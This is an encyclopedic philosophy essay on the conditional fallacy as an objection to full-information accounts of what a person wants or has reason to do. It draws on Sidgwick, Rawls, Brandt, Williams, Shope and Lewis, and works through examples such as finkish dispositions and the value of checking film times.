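# The conditional fallacy in definitions of what a person wants by what an idealized self would want

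## Why wants are defined by an idealized self

People often want things out of ignorance or confusion, so many philosophers define what a person really wants, or what is good for that person, as what they would want with full information and no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call these definitions full-information accounts. Critics argue that they rest on a mistake called the conditional fallacy. Becoming fully informed and rational would change a person, and the change can create or destroy the wants in question. For example, someone who lacks information often has good reason to look for it, but a fully informed version of the same person would have no such reason.

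The best-known example of a misleading want comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams asked whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and was drawn to both answers. It sounds very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet if he drinks it, his desire for gin and his false belief explain his action as reasons ordinarily do. Williams concluded that he has no reason, because reasons concern whether people act rationally as well as why they act. On his rule, a desire gives a person no reason to do something if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would serve it. The man wants to drink what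 is in the bottle only because he thinks it is gin. His desire for gin does not depend on that mistake, but drinking petrol would not satisfy it.

People can want things that are bad for them even when they know the facts. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), describes a man who wants champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or revenge when he knows that reconciliation is in his interest. The man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so his desire does not weaken as it should. People also desire things that disappoint them once they get them. The strength of a desire is also a poor guide to how good its object is. A prudent man learns to suppress his longing for fine weather or great wealth when he cannot get them, but he does not judge them any less good. Sidgwick concluded that what a man actually desires is only his "apparent good". People may also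 lack a desire for something that would be good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. Eating some might still benefit that person.

### Four formulas

The natural remedy is to keep the person's own wants as the standard but improve the conditions under which they form. Sidgwick first considered defining a man's good on the whole as what he would desire if he could foresee all the consequences of seeking it and realise them in imagination. He found this inadequate because some conduct changes what people want afterwards. A man might live out his days as "a contented pig" without regret, having lost the desires that would make him regret it. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's future good as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of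 conduct open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. The requirement to imagine the consequences also handles the champagne case, in which knowledge alone did not change the desire.

Sidgwick thought this definition was an acceptable way to make the ordinary notion precise, and noted that it involves only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no judgment of value. But he thought it was closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, which reintroduces a rational command.

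John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, adopted the formula without the reservation and applied it to whole plans of life. On this account, a person's good depends on the plan he would choose if he knew every relevant fact, including all the consequences of each plan, and had carefully pictured living each one out. He would also make no errors of calculation or reasoning and have no misconceptions about what he really wants. Rawls called the plan chosen under these conditions objectively rational. Real people mostly have to settle for a subjectively rational plan, the best they can find with the information they have, and Rawls did not fault them if it turned out badly.

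The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977, reprinted in 1982), came to the same device from utilitarianism, the view that morality consists in promoting everyone's utility. Harsanyi measured utility by people's preferences, and he held that only a person's own wants can ultimately decide what is good for that person. But people do want things that are bad for them, and he had to explain this without appealing to any standard outside their preferences. He did so by distinguishing a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour, and they may rest on factual error, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned carefully, and were in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice. A person who wants something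 bad for themselves therefore has a manifest preference that conflicts with their true preferences. Harsanyi did not mention vivid imagination, but his requirement about state of mind partly serves the same purpose, since someone in a rage may have the facts right and reason correctly.

Richard Brandt gave the most specific account of how the correction would work. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a process of repeatedly confronting a desire with relevant information, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. He called this cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett remarks in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the name is unfortunate because Brandt did not mean any actual school of therapy. He excluded all other influences, including the prestige of another person, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and even artificially induced relaxation. The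 process does not require omniscience. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes Brandt's ideal agent as responding to all the relevant facts that are available. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise, and Brandt proposed that moral philosophers could replace "good" with "rationally desired".

Whether a desire would survive full information is a question about cause and effect in one person's psychology. Brandt accepted that some desires formed early in life may resist any amount of information, and that these count as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who knows the dangers then has a rational desire to eat, and an alcoholic who has already lost family and job has a rational desire to drink. The complaint seems fair, at least about the word "rational". Such cases also distinguish Brandt's view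 from Harsanyi's, since a craving that no fact can change might still fade in a calmer state of mind. In 1986 Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed self would want its actual self to want.

### The idealized self and the word "would"

Some shorthand will save words. Call the person as they are, with their real ignorance, habits and weaknesses, A. Call the same person, imagined with full information and without errors of reasoning, A+. (Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, uses this notation, as do others.) In its simplest form, a full-information account of a person's good is then:

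*X is good for A if and only if A+ would want X.*

A+ starts with A's own tastes, loyalties and projects, so the A+ of the man with the petrol still likes gin. A+ differs from A only in ways that result from the corrections.

The second half of the formula is a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what would be true if some condition held, whether or not it does. "If he knew what was in the glass, he would not want to drink from it" can be true of the man even if he never finds out. Philosophers usually explain such statements using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On the account developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, the conditional is true if the "then" part is true in the worlds where the "if" part is true and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world. In the nearest worlds where the man knows the glass contains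 petrol, perhaps because he has smelt it or a friend has warned him, he is still thirsty but does not want to drink from it.

A definition of this kind must specify which changes turn the actual person, A, into the idealized self, A+. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, considers a person with no interest in counting blades of grass. In some possible worlds, a surgeon rearranges this person's brain and they acquire the interest, but it would be absurd to conclude that the actual person has a reason to start counting. Definitions usually allow only corrections of fact and reasoning, together with whatever vividness or calm the person needs for the facts to register.

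Williams thought that making A+ kinder and more prudent as well would assume a conclusion that needs an argument. He claimed that every rational deliberator already has an interest in being correctly informed, but that nobody may simply assume every rational deliberator cares about morality. Sobel does not dispute that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts, but he thinks Williams's argument for this is a bad one. If all rational people had an interest in seeing great works of art, it would not follow that they deliberate soundly only while looking at paintings.

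### Wants, welfare and reasons

The same pattern can define what a person truly wants, what is good for them, or what they have reason to do. Harsanyi used it to define true preferences, Sidgwick and Rawls used it to define a person's good, and Williams applied it to reasons.

What a person wants or has reason to do can differ from what is good for her. A mother who would want, if fully informed, to give a kidney to her son truly wants to give it and has a reason to, though the operation may well be bad for her. Accounts of well-being therefore tend to count only some of the idealized self's wants, and Sobel notes that it has proved difficult to say which. Sidgwick addressed this by counting only what a man desires for himself, not what he desires benevolently for others. Philosophers giving accounts of reasons have typically seen no need for such a limit. Having a reason to do something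 also does not settle whether to do it, since, as Williams stressed, a person can have reason to do many things that he has stronger reasons not to do.

Much of the debate about the conditional fallacy has been about reasons, largely because Williams defended internalism about reasons in the same essay. Internalism is the view that a person has a reason to act only if that reason is suitably connected to their own motivation. For Williams, the person must be able to reach the conclusion to act by sound deliberation from motivations they already have. His test case was Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If correct information and clear thinking would not lead him from his present motivations to enlist, then on Williams's view he has no reason to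 enlist, even if his family says he does.

Tubert traces how internalists then ran into the conditional fallacy. They had to stop motives based on false beliefs, such as the wish to drink from the glass of petrol, from giving rise to reasons, so they appealed to the motives of a more rational version of the agent. Critics answered that the actual agent may have a reason to seek information or become more rational, but the idealized version would have no desire to do either because it is already informed and rational.

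This criticism also applies to defining what is good for A, or what A truly wants to do, by what A+ would want to do. Looking for information may be good for A or something A truly wants to do, just as it may be something A has a reason to do. All three definitions explain a fact about A by what A+ would want, and the changes that turn A into A+ may alter whatever that fact depended on.

### Definition and test

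Before choosing, people can ask what they would want if they knew more. Few would object to this as a way to find out what is good for them. Full-information accounts go further and use the answer to define what makes something good for a person. In Sobel's terms, the wants of A+, the idealized version of A, "ground" the truth about A's good and do not merely track it.

Rawls used the idealized self's choice as a standard for judging a person's life, but he did not expect people to deliberate as that self would. Deliberation takes time and effort, and he thought it rational to stop when more of it is no longer worth the trouble. Some people might even follow their impulses all their lives and happen upon the life they would have chosen with full deliberation. But for Rawls, saying that they were fortunate, and did not merely feel so, requires the standard of what they would have chosen.

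David Enoch has argued that this ambition undermines the reason for idealizing. In an example of his that Sobel quotes, a person who wants to know the time has reason to check that their watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. Enoch thinks that correcting people's wants likewise makes sense if wants are a way of detecting a good that exists independently of them, and much less sense if wants are what make things good. Sobel replies that information has another purpose, which is to let a person respond to the option as it really is. He compares this to an ice-cream tasting in which the testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, so that the taster responds to the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste. The testers can do this with no particular winner in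 mind. This seems a good answer where the correction concerns what an option is like, as it does with the petrol. It is less clear that it covers everything else the formulas build into A+, such as Harsanyi's favourable state of mind.

A definition also has to meet a higher standard than a test. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88 made this point in 2013 about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They read the proposal as a technique for learning what people value. Such a technique needs only to be reasonably accurate, whereas a definition of value must give a clear and plausible answer in every case. If something is good for A but A+ would not want it, that single case refutes the definition, though a test that gets the case wrong may still be worth using.

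## The logical form of the conditional fallacy

The philosopher Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy in a 1978 paper, *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. People commit it when they define a fact by a counterfactual conditional and overlook that making the "if" part true could change the fact they are defining. Chappell (2006), in *Dispositions and the Counterfactual Fallacy*, takes Shope's idea to be that meeting the condition can have a confounding influence on the case. For example, Chappell notes that a person's idealized self would believe "I am ideal", but it does not follow that the actual person ought to believe it.

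Shope's targets included Rawls and Brandt, but the mistake is not limited to definitions of wants. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, retell an example of Shope's about knowledge. On one theory, a person's justified belief is not knowledge if there is some truth such that, if they were justified in believing it, they would no longer be justified in the original belief. Suppose it is raining in Lima, and Ann, who has never thought about the weather there, is aware that she has no belief that it is raining there. If she came to believe with good reason that it was raining in Lima, she would no longer be justified in thinking that she had no such belief. So on this theory the rain in Lima prevents Ann from knowing an obvious fact about her own mind. The theory goes wrong because it tests her belief in a situation where that belief would no longer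 be true.

### How the schema fails

Girard and Moretti, in *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, give the general form of the definitions at risk. Let p be the statement to define, and let a and b be the two parts of the conditional:

*Necessarily, p if and only if, were a the case, b would be the case.*

Such a definition has the form □(p ↔ (a □→ b)), where □ means "necessarily" and □→ is the counterfactual "if ... were the case, ... would be". In the simple full-information account, p is "X is good for A", a is "A has full information and reasons without error", and b is "A wants X". The □ at the front is needed because a definition has to hold in every possible situation, including those in which a is true.

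Trouble arises when a's being the case would change whether p. Suppose that p is actually true but would be false if a were the case. The definition then gives a false "no":

1. In the nearest possible worlds where a is true, p is false.
2. The definition holds in those worlds too. Since p is false there, the conditional "were a the case, b would be the case" is also false there.
3. But a is already the case in those worlds. If b were the case as well, the conditional would be true there, so b must be false.
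4. So in the nearest worlds where a is true, b is false. That makes the conditional false in the actual world, and by the definition p is actually false.

Now suppose that p is actually false but would be true if a were the case. This time the definition gives a false "yes":

1. In the nearest worlds where a is true, p is true.
2. By the definition, the conditional is true in those worlds.
3. Since a is the case there and the conditional is true, b is the case there too.
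4. So b would be the case if a were. The conditional is true in the actual world, and by the definition p is actually true.

On the standard theory of counterfactuals both arguments are valid, though Girard and Moretti note that the argument for the false "no" requires a to be possible. "Fallacy" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since in logic textbooks it usually means an invalid inference. The conclusions are false because a premise is false. If a would change p, that premise must be the definition.

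### Live wires and fragile glasses

Physical dispositions give the clearest cases. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. Many philosophers once thought they could define dispositions by simple conditionals, so that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), credits C. B. Martin with refuting this idea. Martin's argument circulated by word of mouth for years before he published it in 1994.

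One could define a wire as live if and only if current would flow from it to any conductor that touched it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches the wire. In one setting, the device cuts the current at that moment. A live wire attached to it would go dead if a conductor touched it, and no current would flow. The definition therefore wrongly classifies the wire as dead while nothing is touching it. In the other setting, the device makes a dead wire live for as long as a conductor touches it. Current would flow from this wire if a conductor touched it, so the definition wrongly classifies the wire as live while nothing is touching it. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as anything put it to the test.

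Defenders of the simple definition can object that no real device reacts instantly. If the electro-fink is a little slow, some current flows before it acts, and the definition gives the right answer. Lewis replies by choosing a response that takes time, a flow of current strong and long enough to electrocute someone. A fast circuit-breaker can cut off the current before then, so the example no longer needs exotic machinery.

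One could also defend the definition by counting the device as part of what gives the wire its dispositions, so that the wire has the complicated disposition to go dead on contact. Lewis answers with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a particular fragile glass. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but if anything ever strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it sturdy. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, which are certainly fragile. Lewis thinks exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass must be fragile too, even though it would not break if struck.

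Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, accepts that the protected glass is fragile and that the wire with the circuit-breaker is live. But he denies that the glass "is disposed to break when struck", because he thinks dispositions can depend on an object's surroundings, so that a match in a kitchen is disposed to light while a duplicate in a vacuum is not. In his view, finkish cases refute conditional definitions of ordinary words such as "live" and "fragile", but not the conditional definition of "is disposed to", the technical phrase that philosophers put in their place. The refutation of the ordinary-word definitions is enough for the objection to full-information accounts, because those accounts also try to define things people ordinarily talk about, such as what is good for someone.

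A glass with a sorcerer is an odd model for a person, since learning the facts changes the person from within. Mark Johnston's chameleon, which Girard and Moretti describe, is a closer match. It is green as it sits in the dark, but it is so shy that it would blush bright red as soon as anyone came close enough to see it. If being a certain colour means looking that colour to a normal observer in good light, the chameleon is already red, not green, because the observer's arrival would change its colour.

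### What Lewis holds fixed

Lewis did not give up on conditionals. He observed that a disposition normally has a causal basis, some property of the object that would work together with the stimulus to produce the response. For a fragile glass this is presumably something about its molecular structure. When the sorcerer casts his spell, he removes the basis. Lewis therefore asks what would happen if the stimulus arrived and the basis stayed. Leaving out some detail about timing, his reformed analysis is:

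*An object is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it now has some intrinsic property B such that, if it underwent the stimulus and kept B for long enough, the stimulus and its having B would together cause the response.*

An intrinsic property is one that an object has in itself, apart from its surroundings. The sorcerer's glass has such a property, so it now counts as fragile. We have to imagine that something strikes the glass and the spell does not alter its structure, which is further from reality than the spell working. But conditionals can have far-fetched "if" parts, and "if it were struck, it would not break" is consistent with "if it were struck and kept its structure, it would break".

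The false "yes" is harder to rule out. Suppose breaking requires two properties, and a sturdy glass has only one of them but would gain the other if struck. The property it already has would then be part of the cause of its breaking, and the analysis would wrongly count the glass as fragile. Lewis therefore requires B to include all of the object's own properties that help cause the breaking.

Lewis explains why the analysis cannot hold everything about the glass fixed. If something strikes a glass but the glass's intrinsic character does not change at all, the glass does not bend, vibrate or carry a shock wave, so it does not break. The analysis has to let the stimulus have its normal effects while holding the basis of the disposition fixed. Philosophers have modelled repairs of full-information accounts on Lewis's analysis, though it is hard to see how to keep someone's ignorance fixed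 while supposing them fully informed.

Another quick repair is to add "other things being equal" to the simple conditional. Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, sets out Martin's reply. The added clause has to exclude exactly the cases in which something like an electro-fink interferes, but those cases seem to have nothing in common except that the wire is live and the conditional is false, or the reverse. To apply the clause, people would already have to know what it is for a wire to be live, which the definition was supposed to explain.

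Yli-Vakkuri thinks that antidotes refute Lewis's analysis. A person who swallows poison together with its antidote survives, although the poison keeps both its disposition to kill and the chemical basis for it. Lewis had considered cases like this, and preferred to specify the stimulus in the definition of a poison more carefully, as swallowing it without its antidote. That is a reasonable answer for poison, because we know what an antidote is, but it would help less with a disposition if nobody could list everything that might interfere with it.

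### Truth and ideal inquirers

In the examples so far, the "if" part changes the fact by causing something to happen, but the connection can also be purely logical. Alvin Plantinga gave such a case in his 1982 address *How to be an Anti-realist*, which Brogaard and Salerno discuss. He argued against the view that truth depends on what inquirers could find out. On this view, necessarily, a statement is true if and only if ideally rational inquirers would believe it in ideal conditions for inquiry. The view resembles a full-information account, with truth in place of a person's good and belief in place of wanting.

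Plantinga applied the definition to a statement about the ideal conditions themselves. Let Q be the statement that ideal conditions for inquiry obtain. In outline, the argument runs:

1. By the definition, Q is true if and only if inquirers would believe Q were Q the case.
2. Suppose Q is true. Then inquirers would believe Q were Q the case. Since Q is the case, they do believe it.
3. So if Q is true, inquirers believe Q. This follows from the definition alone, and the definition holds necessarily, so it is true in every possible world.
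4. Therefore, were Q the case, inquirers would believe Q.
5. By step 1, Q is true.

So ideal conditions for inquiry hold now. If whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, the same reasoning shows that they hold in every possible world. The argument uses no evidence about the state of human knowledge, and its conclusion is plainly false of that knowledge. Since ideal conditions include a suitably placed inquirer, Plantinga inferred that people who define truth in this way should believe in God.

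Brogaard and Salerno think the argument shows that the definition is bad and has little to do with God. They first point out that Plantinga assumed one set of conditions is ideal for judging every statement. A more plausible version of the view allows each statement its own ideal conditions. The ideal conditions for judging whether a bridge is safe may differ from the ideal conditions for judging whether the first set holds, so the step from the definition to line 1 fails.

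The weaker version also has a problem. Take the statement "conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true". If conditions are ideal for judging this statement, then there is a statement for which they are ideal, namely this one, and so it is true. The "if" part of the definition again guarantees the fact that the definition was meant to explain. Brogaard and Salerno use reasoning much like Plantinga's to derive that the statement is true in every possible world, so there could not have been a world without inquirers. This conclusion is less dramatic than the existence of an omniscient being, but it is still hard to believe. They say the problem arises because the "if" part is not always logically independent of what the definition defines.

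Girard and Moretti defend the view by arguing that proofs of this kind are valid only on controversial metaphysical assumptions, which someone who defines truth by ideal belief need not accept. Their reply concerns proofs in which the "if" part logically guarantees the fact. They don't address arguments like the one about the wire, in which the "if" part brings the fact about. Most of the standard objections to full-information accounts are of that second sort, because becoming informed changes what a person wants or has reason to do.

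### Whether conditionals are to blame

So many failures raise the question of whether definitions should use conditionals at all. Chappell jokes that one critic's complaint amounts to calling any use of them a fallacy. Michael Fara concluded in 2005 that conditionals are unsuited to stating when something has a disposition, and proposed using statements of habit instead, such as "Mary smokes when she gets home from work". Yli-Vakkuri argues that Fara's account of these statements turns them back into conditionals with an "other things being equal" clause, so it faces Martin's problem too.

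Not every conditional definition commits the conditional fallacy. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any statement p is equivalent to "if one and one were two, p would be the case". This is useless as a definition, but it doesn't commit the fallacy, because nothing has to change for its "if" part to be true. Whether a definition is at risk depends on what its "if" part would change.

A definition that uses a conditional can also fail for reasons unrelated to the conditional fallacy. Chappell imagines soluble salt that, by an incredible quantum coincidence, would pass straight through a glass of water and land undissolved on the table. Hájek imagines a fragile glass that has a 90% chance of breaking if struck, or that has one strong spot where a blow would do no harm. In either case, he thinks it is false that the glass would break if struck, because it might not. He argues that these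 cases also defeat Lewis's reformed analysis, because if the glass survives, nothing has caused it to break. But the stimulus doesn't change whether the glass is fragile or the salt is soluble, so these are not cases of the conditional fallacy. A critic who uses the fallacy against a full-information account therefore has to show that becoming the idealized self changes the fact the account is meant to define, not just that the account gives a wrong answer.

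Bonevac, Dever and Sosa (2006), in *The Conditional Fallacy*, think that finkish cases expose assumptions people make about conditionals, rather than providing a general recipe for refuting conditional definitions. They question strong centering, the principle that every possible world is nearer to itself than any other world is. Strong centering supports two rules. The first is that if a and b are both true, then b would be true if a were true. The second is that if a is true, and b would be true if a were true, then b is true. The third step of the argument for the false "no" uses one of these rules, and the third step of the argument for the false "yes" uses the other. Bonevac and colleagues suggest investigating a "neighborhood" conditional, which does not obey all the usual rules.

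If they are right, the general proofs are less secure than they look, but this may not rescue the definitions. The wire with the circuit-breaker is a problem for conditional definitions even without a proof, since it is live and yet, in the ordinary sense of "would", it would not electrocute anyone who touched it. Even Hájek accepts this. Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi all seem to use "would" in this ordinary sense when they describe what a better-informed person would want. A defender who replaces it with a new conditional has to explain which possible situations the new conditional covers, and will probably end up with a different account of a person's good.

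## Wants that idealization removes or adds

On the simplest full-information account of reasons, A has reason to do something if and only if A's idealized self, A+, would be motivated to do it. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, calls this view naïve subjectivism. Sobel thinks that Sidgwick, Brandt and Williams all let the idealized self's own motives determine a person's reasons in this way. Robertson disagrees about Williams, whose deliberator needs to be informed and rational only about the act in question.

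Some wants that A has good reason to act on disappear when A becomes A+, so the definition wrongly excludes them. A+ also acquires wants that A lacks, and the definition wrongly includes any that would do A no good if satisfied.

### Looking up the film times

Muehlhauser and crazy88 give an example of a want that idealization removes. Someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts should look up the times. A fully informed version of this person already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up. The definition therefore implies that the actual person has no reason to look them up.

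A numerical example shows how large the mistake is. Suppose the film starts at 7 or at 9, and A thinks the two times equally likely. Arriving at the right time is worth 10 to A, arriving at the wrong time is worth 0, and the time and trouble of checking take away 1. Guessing is then worth 5 on average. Checking ensures that A arrives at the right time, so it is worth 9. A should therefore check, since checking is worth 4 more than guessing.

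The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. For A it is 5, before subtracting the loss from checking itself. For A+ it is 0, because A+ would arrive at the right time anyway, so checking would only lose A+ 1.

The result does not require even odds. If A's better guess has probability *q* of being right, guessing is worth 10*q* and checking is still worth 9, so the gain from checking is 9 − 10*q*.

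| Confidence in the better guess | Going without checking | Checking first | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9 | −0.5 |
| 100% (A+) | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The definition applies the answer in the bottom row to everyone. That answer is right for people who are more than 90% sure when the film starts, since checking isn't worth the trouble for them. For anyone less sure it is wrong, and the less they know, the more they need guidance and the more they lose by doing as A+ would.

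This is the false "no" of the general schema. A has reason to look up the time but would have no such reason if fully informed, so a conditional about a fully informed A gives the wrong answer. Robertson points out that the two parts of the conditional also conflict, because nobody who is fully informed and fully rational can be motivated to gather information. The example therefore doesn't depend on checking having a drawback, since A+ would have no motive to check even if it had none.

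### Wants that disappear

Other wants for information disappear in the same way. Robertson's example is a person whose ignorance gives them a reason to go to the library. A+ would have no motive to do that, or to ask for directions, have a medical test or read reviews before buying a car. In these cases the person wants the information in order to get something else, but sometimes not knowing is part of what makes an activity worthwhile. A reader halfway through a detective novel wants to find out who did it, while A+ already knows.

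Correcting A's reasoning and self-command removes other wants. Someone who can't stop at one biscuit has reason not to keep biscuits in the house. If A+ can stop at one, it has no such reason and might well buy a packet. Someone who is bad with figures has reason to ask a friend to look over a loan agreement, which A+ could check alone. How many of these wants disappear depends on how much a definition corrects. If a compulsive eater's craving survives the correction, as it may on Brandt's account, the idealized eater would still want the biscuits out of the house.

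People have some reasons only because the ideal conditions do not hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) explains. A squash player who has lost badly, for instance, may have reason to keep away from the winner because he might hit the winner in a rage. John McDowell had tied a person's reasons to what they would be motivated to do if they were ideally virtuous. Williams objected that people who fall short of full virtue have reasons that a fully virtuous person lacks. Other philosophers then raised the same kind of objection against Williams, pointing out that some people have certain reasons precisely because they cannot deliberate soundly.

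Robertson constructs an example to test Williams's view. The film times are no problem for that view, because a person who knows they don't know the time, and sees that they may miss the film, can reason their way to checking. But suppose that Emma's brain makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain to anyone who can already deliberate soundly, even in just one case. Emma seems to have a reason to take the pill, but a version of her who could deliberate soundly about this single question would have no motive to take it. Robertson calls the case contrived and leaves open whether it is a genuine counterexample. That it is contrived is a weak defence for anyone offering a definition, because a definition has to hold in far-fetched cases too.

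Idealizing a whole society can cause the same problem. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, discusses Nicholas Southwood's theory that an act is wrong if people who were all perfectly rational in deliberating together would agree to live by a code forbidding it. Such people would never settle a disagreement by coercion, and they would all know this. A rule against coercion would not change their behavior, but it would make their code more complicated and harder to teach, so they would have some reason to leave it out. The theory then seems to imply that coercion is not wrong, even though real people do coerce each other and need the rule. Southwood has replied that the theory escapes the objection if one considers more carefully what moral principles are for.

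### Wants that appear

The usual example of an added want is a wine example that Sobel takes from James Griffin's book *Well-Being*. A+ knows what every wine is like and so presumably has a refined palate. A+ may therefore value an expensive, complex wine far more than a cheap one, though A cannot tell them apart. If A+ prefers the expensive wine only for its taste, that wine is hardly better for A than the cheap one. But A+ would be motivated to buy it, so the definition implies that A has reason to buy it too.

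Here the schema wrongly implies that the expensive wine is much better for A. It would be if A had the palate that full information brings, but A doesn't. Similarly, if A+ knows Russian, A+ may want to read a Russian novel in the original, which would be dull for A, who can't read Russian.

A defender cannot ignore every want that A+ has and A lacks, because full-information accounts are meant partly to discover such wants. Someone who has never tried pineapple, for example, may enjoy it just as they are, whereas A would get nothing extra from the expensive wine. The simple definition does not distinguish these cases because it depends only on what A+ would be motivated to do.

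Idealization also removes a want in the wine example. If A could learn to appreciate good wine, A may have some reason to take a tasting course, but A+ has no use for one. The definition therefore implies that A has reason to buy the bottle, which would be wasted on A, and no reason to take the course that might make it worth buying.

Sobel concludes that idealization changes people so much that it would be surprising if the same things were good for both versions. This seems right about the wine, but some things are good or bad for both. Petrol, for example, is bad for A and A+ alike, because it harms a drinker whatever the drinker knows. The simple definition is reasonably safe unless the value of an option to A depends on something that the idealization changes, such as A's ignorance, weakness or untrained taste.

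### Shope on Rawls and Brandt

In the same year that he named the conditional fallacy, Shope (1978) argued in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* that Rawls's and Brandt's definitions fail mainly because they contain counterfactual conditionals. He was criticizing Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and papers that Brandt had published before his 1979 book.

In one of those papers, from 1972, Brandt already proposed that people clean up their desires by cognitive psychotherapy, so that the knowable facts would influence those desires as much as possible. Shope thought it more important that facts have too little influence on some desires in the person's actual situation. A belief that begins as a prejudice can become rational if the person later gets good evidence for it, and Shope also complained that Brandt ignored the possibility of something similar happening to desires.

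Shope wanted to avoid conditionals, and tried defining rational desire by causal relations among a person's actual desires and beliefs. But he thought this approach ran into so many further problems that nobody could yet define rational desire. The best he could offer, which he admitted was unexciting, was that rational desires are those that manifest rationality, or at least do not conflict with it. This gives a person much less guidance than Rawls's or Brandt's formula, though that doesn't make either formula true.

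Neither Rawls nor Brandt seems to have answered Shope directly. Brandt's book, published the following year, kept a conditional definition. But parts of both accounts could be used to reply to cases like the one about film times.

Rawls could appeal to his distinction between objectively and subjectively rational plans. If the film starts at 7, the objectively rational plan is to turn up at 7 without checking, and A would be better off by 1 that way. Checking belongs to the subjectively rational plan, the best A can make with the information available. Ordinary speech gives this distinction some support because, as Sobel observes, people say they had a reason all along to do something, even if they had no way of knowing it at the time. He contrasts such reasons with what it is rational to do, which depends on the information a person has or could reasonably get.

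This is a reasonable answer about the film, but people also say that A has a reason to look up the time, and a definition that covers only the objective plan leaves this reason out. The answer does not help with the biscuits, where the problem is weakness. A may already know that the whole packet will be gone by evening, and even when all the facts are known, the best plan for A is not to buy it. Rawls could say that a fully informed chooser would know about the weakness and allow for it. But that chooser would be making a plan for A to carry out, while the simple definition depends only on what A+ would be motivated to do.

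As Shope noted, Brandt's article dealt only with intrinsic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake, and Shope chose his counterexamples accordingly. Hardly anyone wants to look up film times for its own sake. A defender of Brandt could therefore use A+ to decide which of A's intrinsic desires count, such as the desire to see the film, and work out the means from A's own information and abilities. On this version, A should check the time, leave the biscuits in the shop and ask a friend about the loan.

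That deals with most of the wants that idealization removes, but it no longer defines every reason by what A+ would do. It doesn't deal with the detective novel, because the reader may want to find out who did it for its own sake, and A+ cannot still want to find out. Nor does it clearly solve the problem of the wine. If A+ wants the complex taste for its own sake, A seems to have a reason to train their palate to experience it, but it is doubtful that someone happy with cheap wine has such a reason.

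### Whether A+ would still value information

A simpler defence is that A+ would still value information, even though A+ needs no more of it. Sobel allowed that if every rational deliberator has an interest in being correctly informed, as Williams claimed, this might help show that everyone has a reason to become informed. If A+ keeps this interest, perhaps the definition can give A a reason to look up the film times after all.

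A+'s interest in being informed is already satisfied. A+ can care a great deal about being informed and still have no motive to go to a library, just as someone who likes to be warm does not put on a coat in a heated room. As Sobel says, a fully informed self would never want more information for itself. The simple definition bases A's reasons on what A+ would be motivated to do, so an interest that A+ has no motive to act on cannot give A a reason.

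The defence works better if A+ values knowledge for its own sake and the definition concerns A's good. Suppose A would be glad to understand how the universe began. A+ already understands it and may want to go on understanding it. If a person's good is whatever A+ would want, then this understanding is good for A, which seems correct. But the definition still doesn't give A a reason to read a book about how the universe began. To supply that reason, the defender has to add that A has reason to pursue whatever A+ is glad to have, and then A's reasons no longer depend only on what A+ would be motivated to do.

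Even with this addition, the defence gives the wrong weight to different pieces of information. Knowing a film time has little or no value for its own sake. Its value to A depends on how uncertain A is and what A stands to lose, so the value of information is 5 for someone with no idea of the time but only 0.5 for someone who is 95% sure. If A+ values all knowledge for its own sake, A has as much reason to memorise a stranger's telephone number as to find out when the film starts. If A+ instead values knowledge only when it is useful for a choice, the film time has no value to A+ once A+ knows everything relevant.

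Some people enjoy looking things up. A+ might still like browsing in a library, in which case the definition correctly implies that A has a reason to browse. But this covers only enjoyment that survives knowing what is in the books. A+ could admire how a detective novel is put together, for example, but would already know the ending and so could not feel suspense about it.

The defence does not cover the expensive wine, and extending it to self-control brings back the original difficulty, because A+ may value self-control and have plenty of it, and so have no motive to keep biscuits out of the house.

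## From the idealized self's example to its advice

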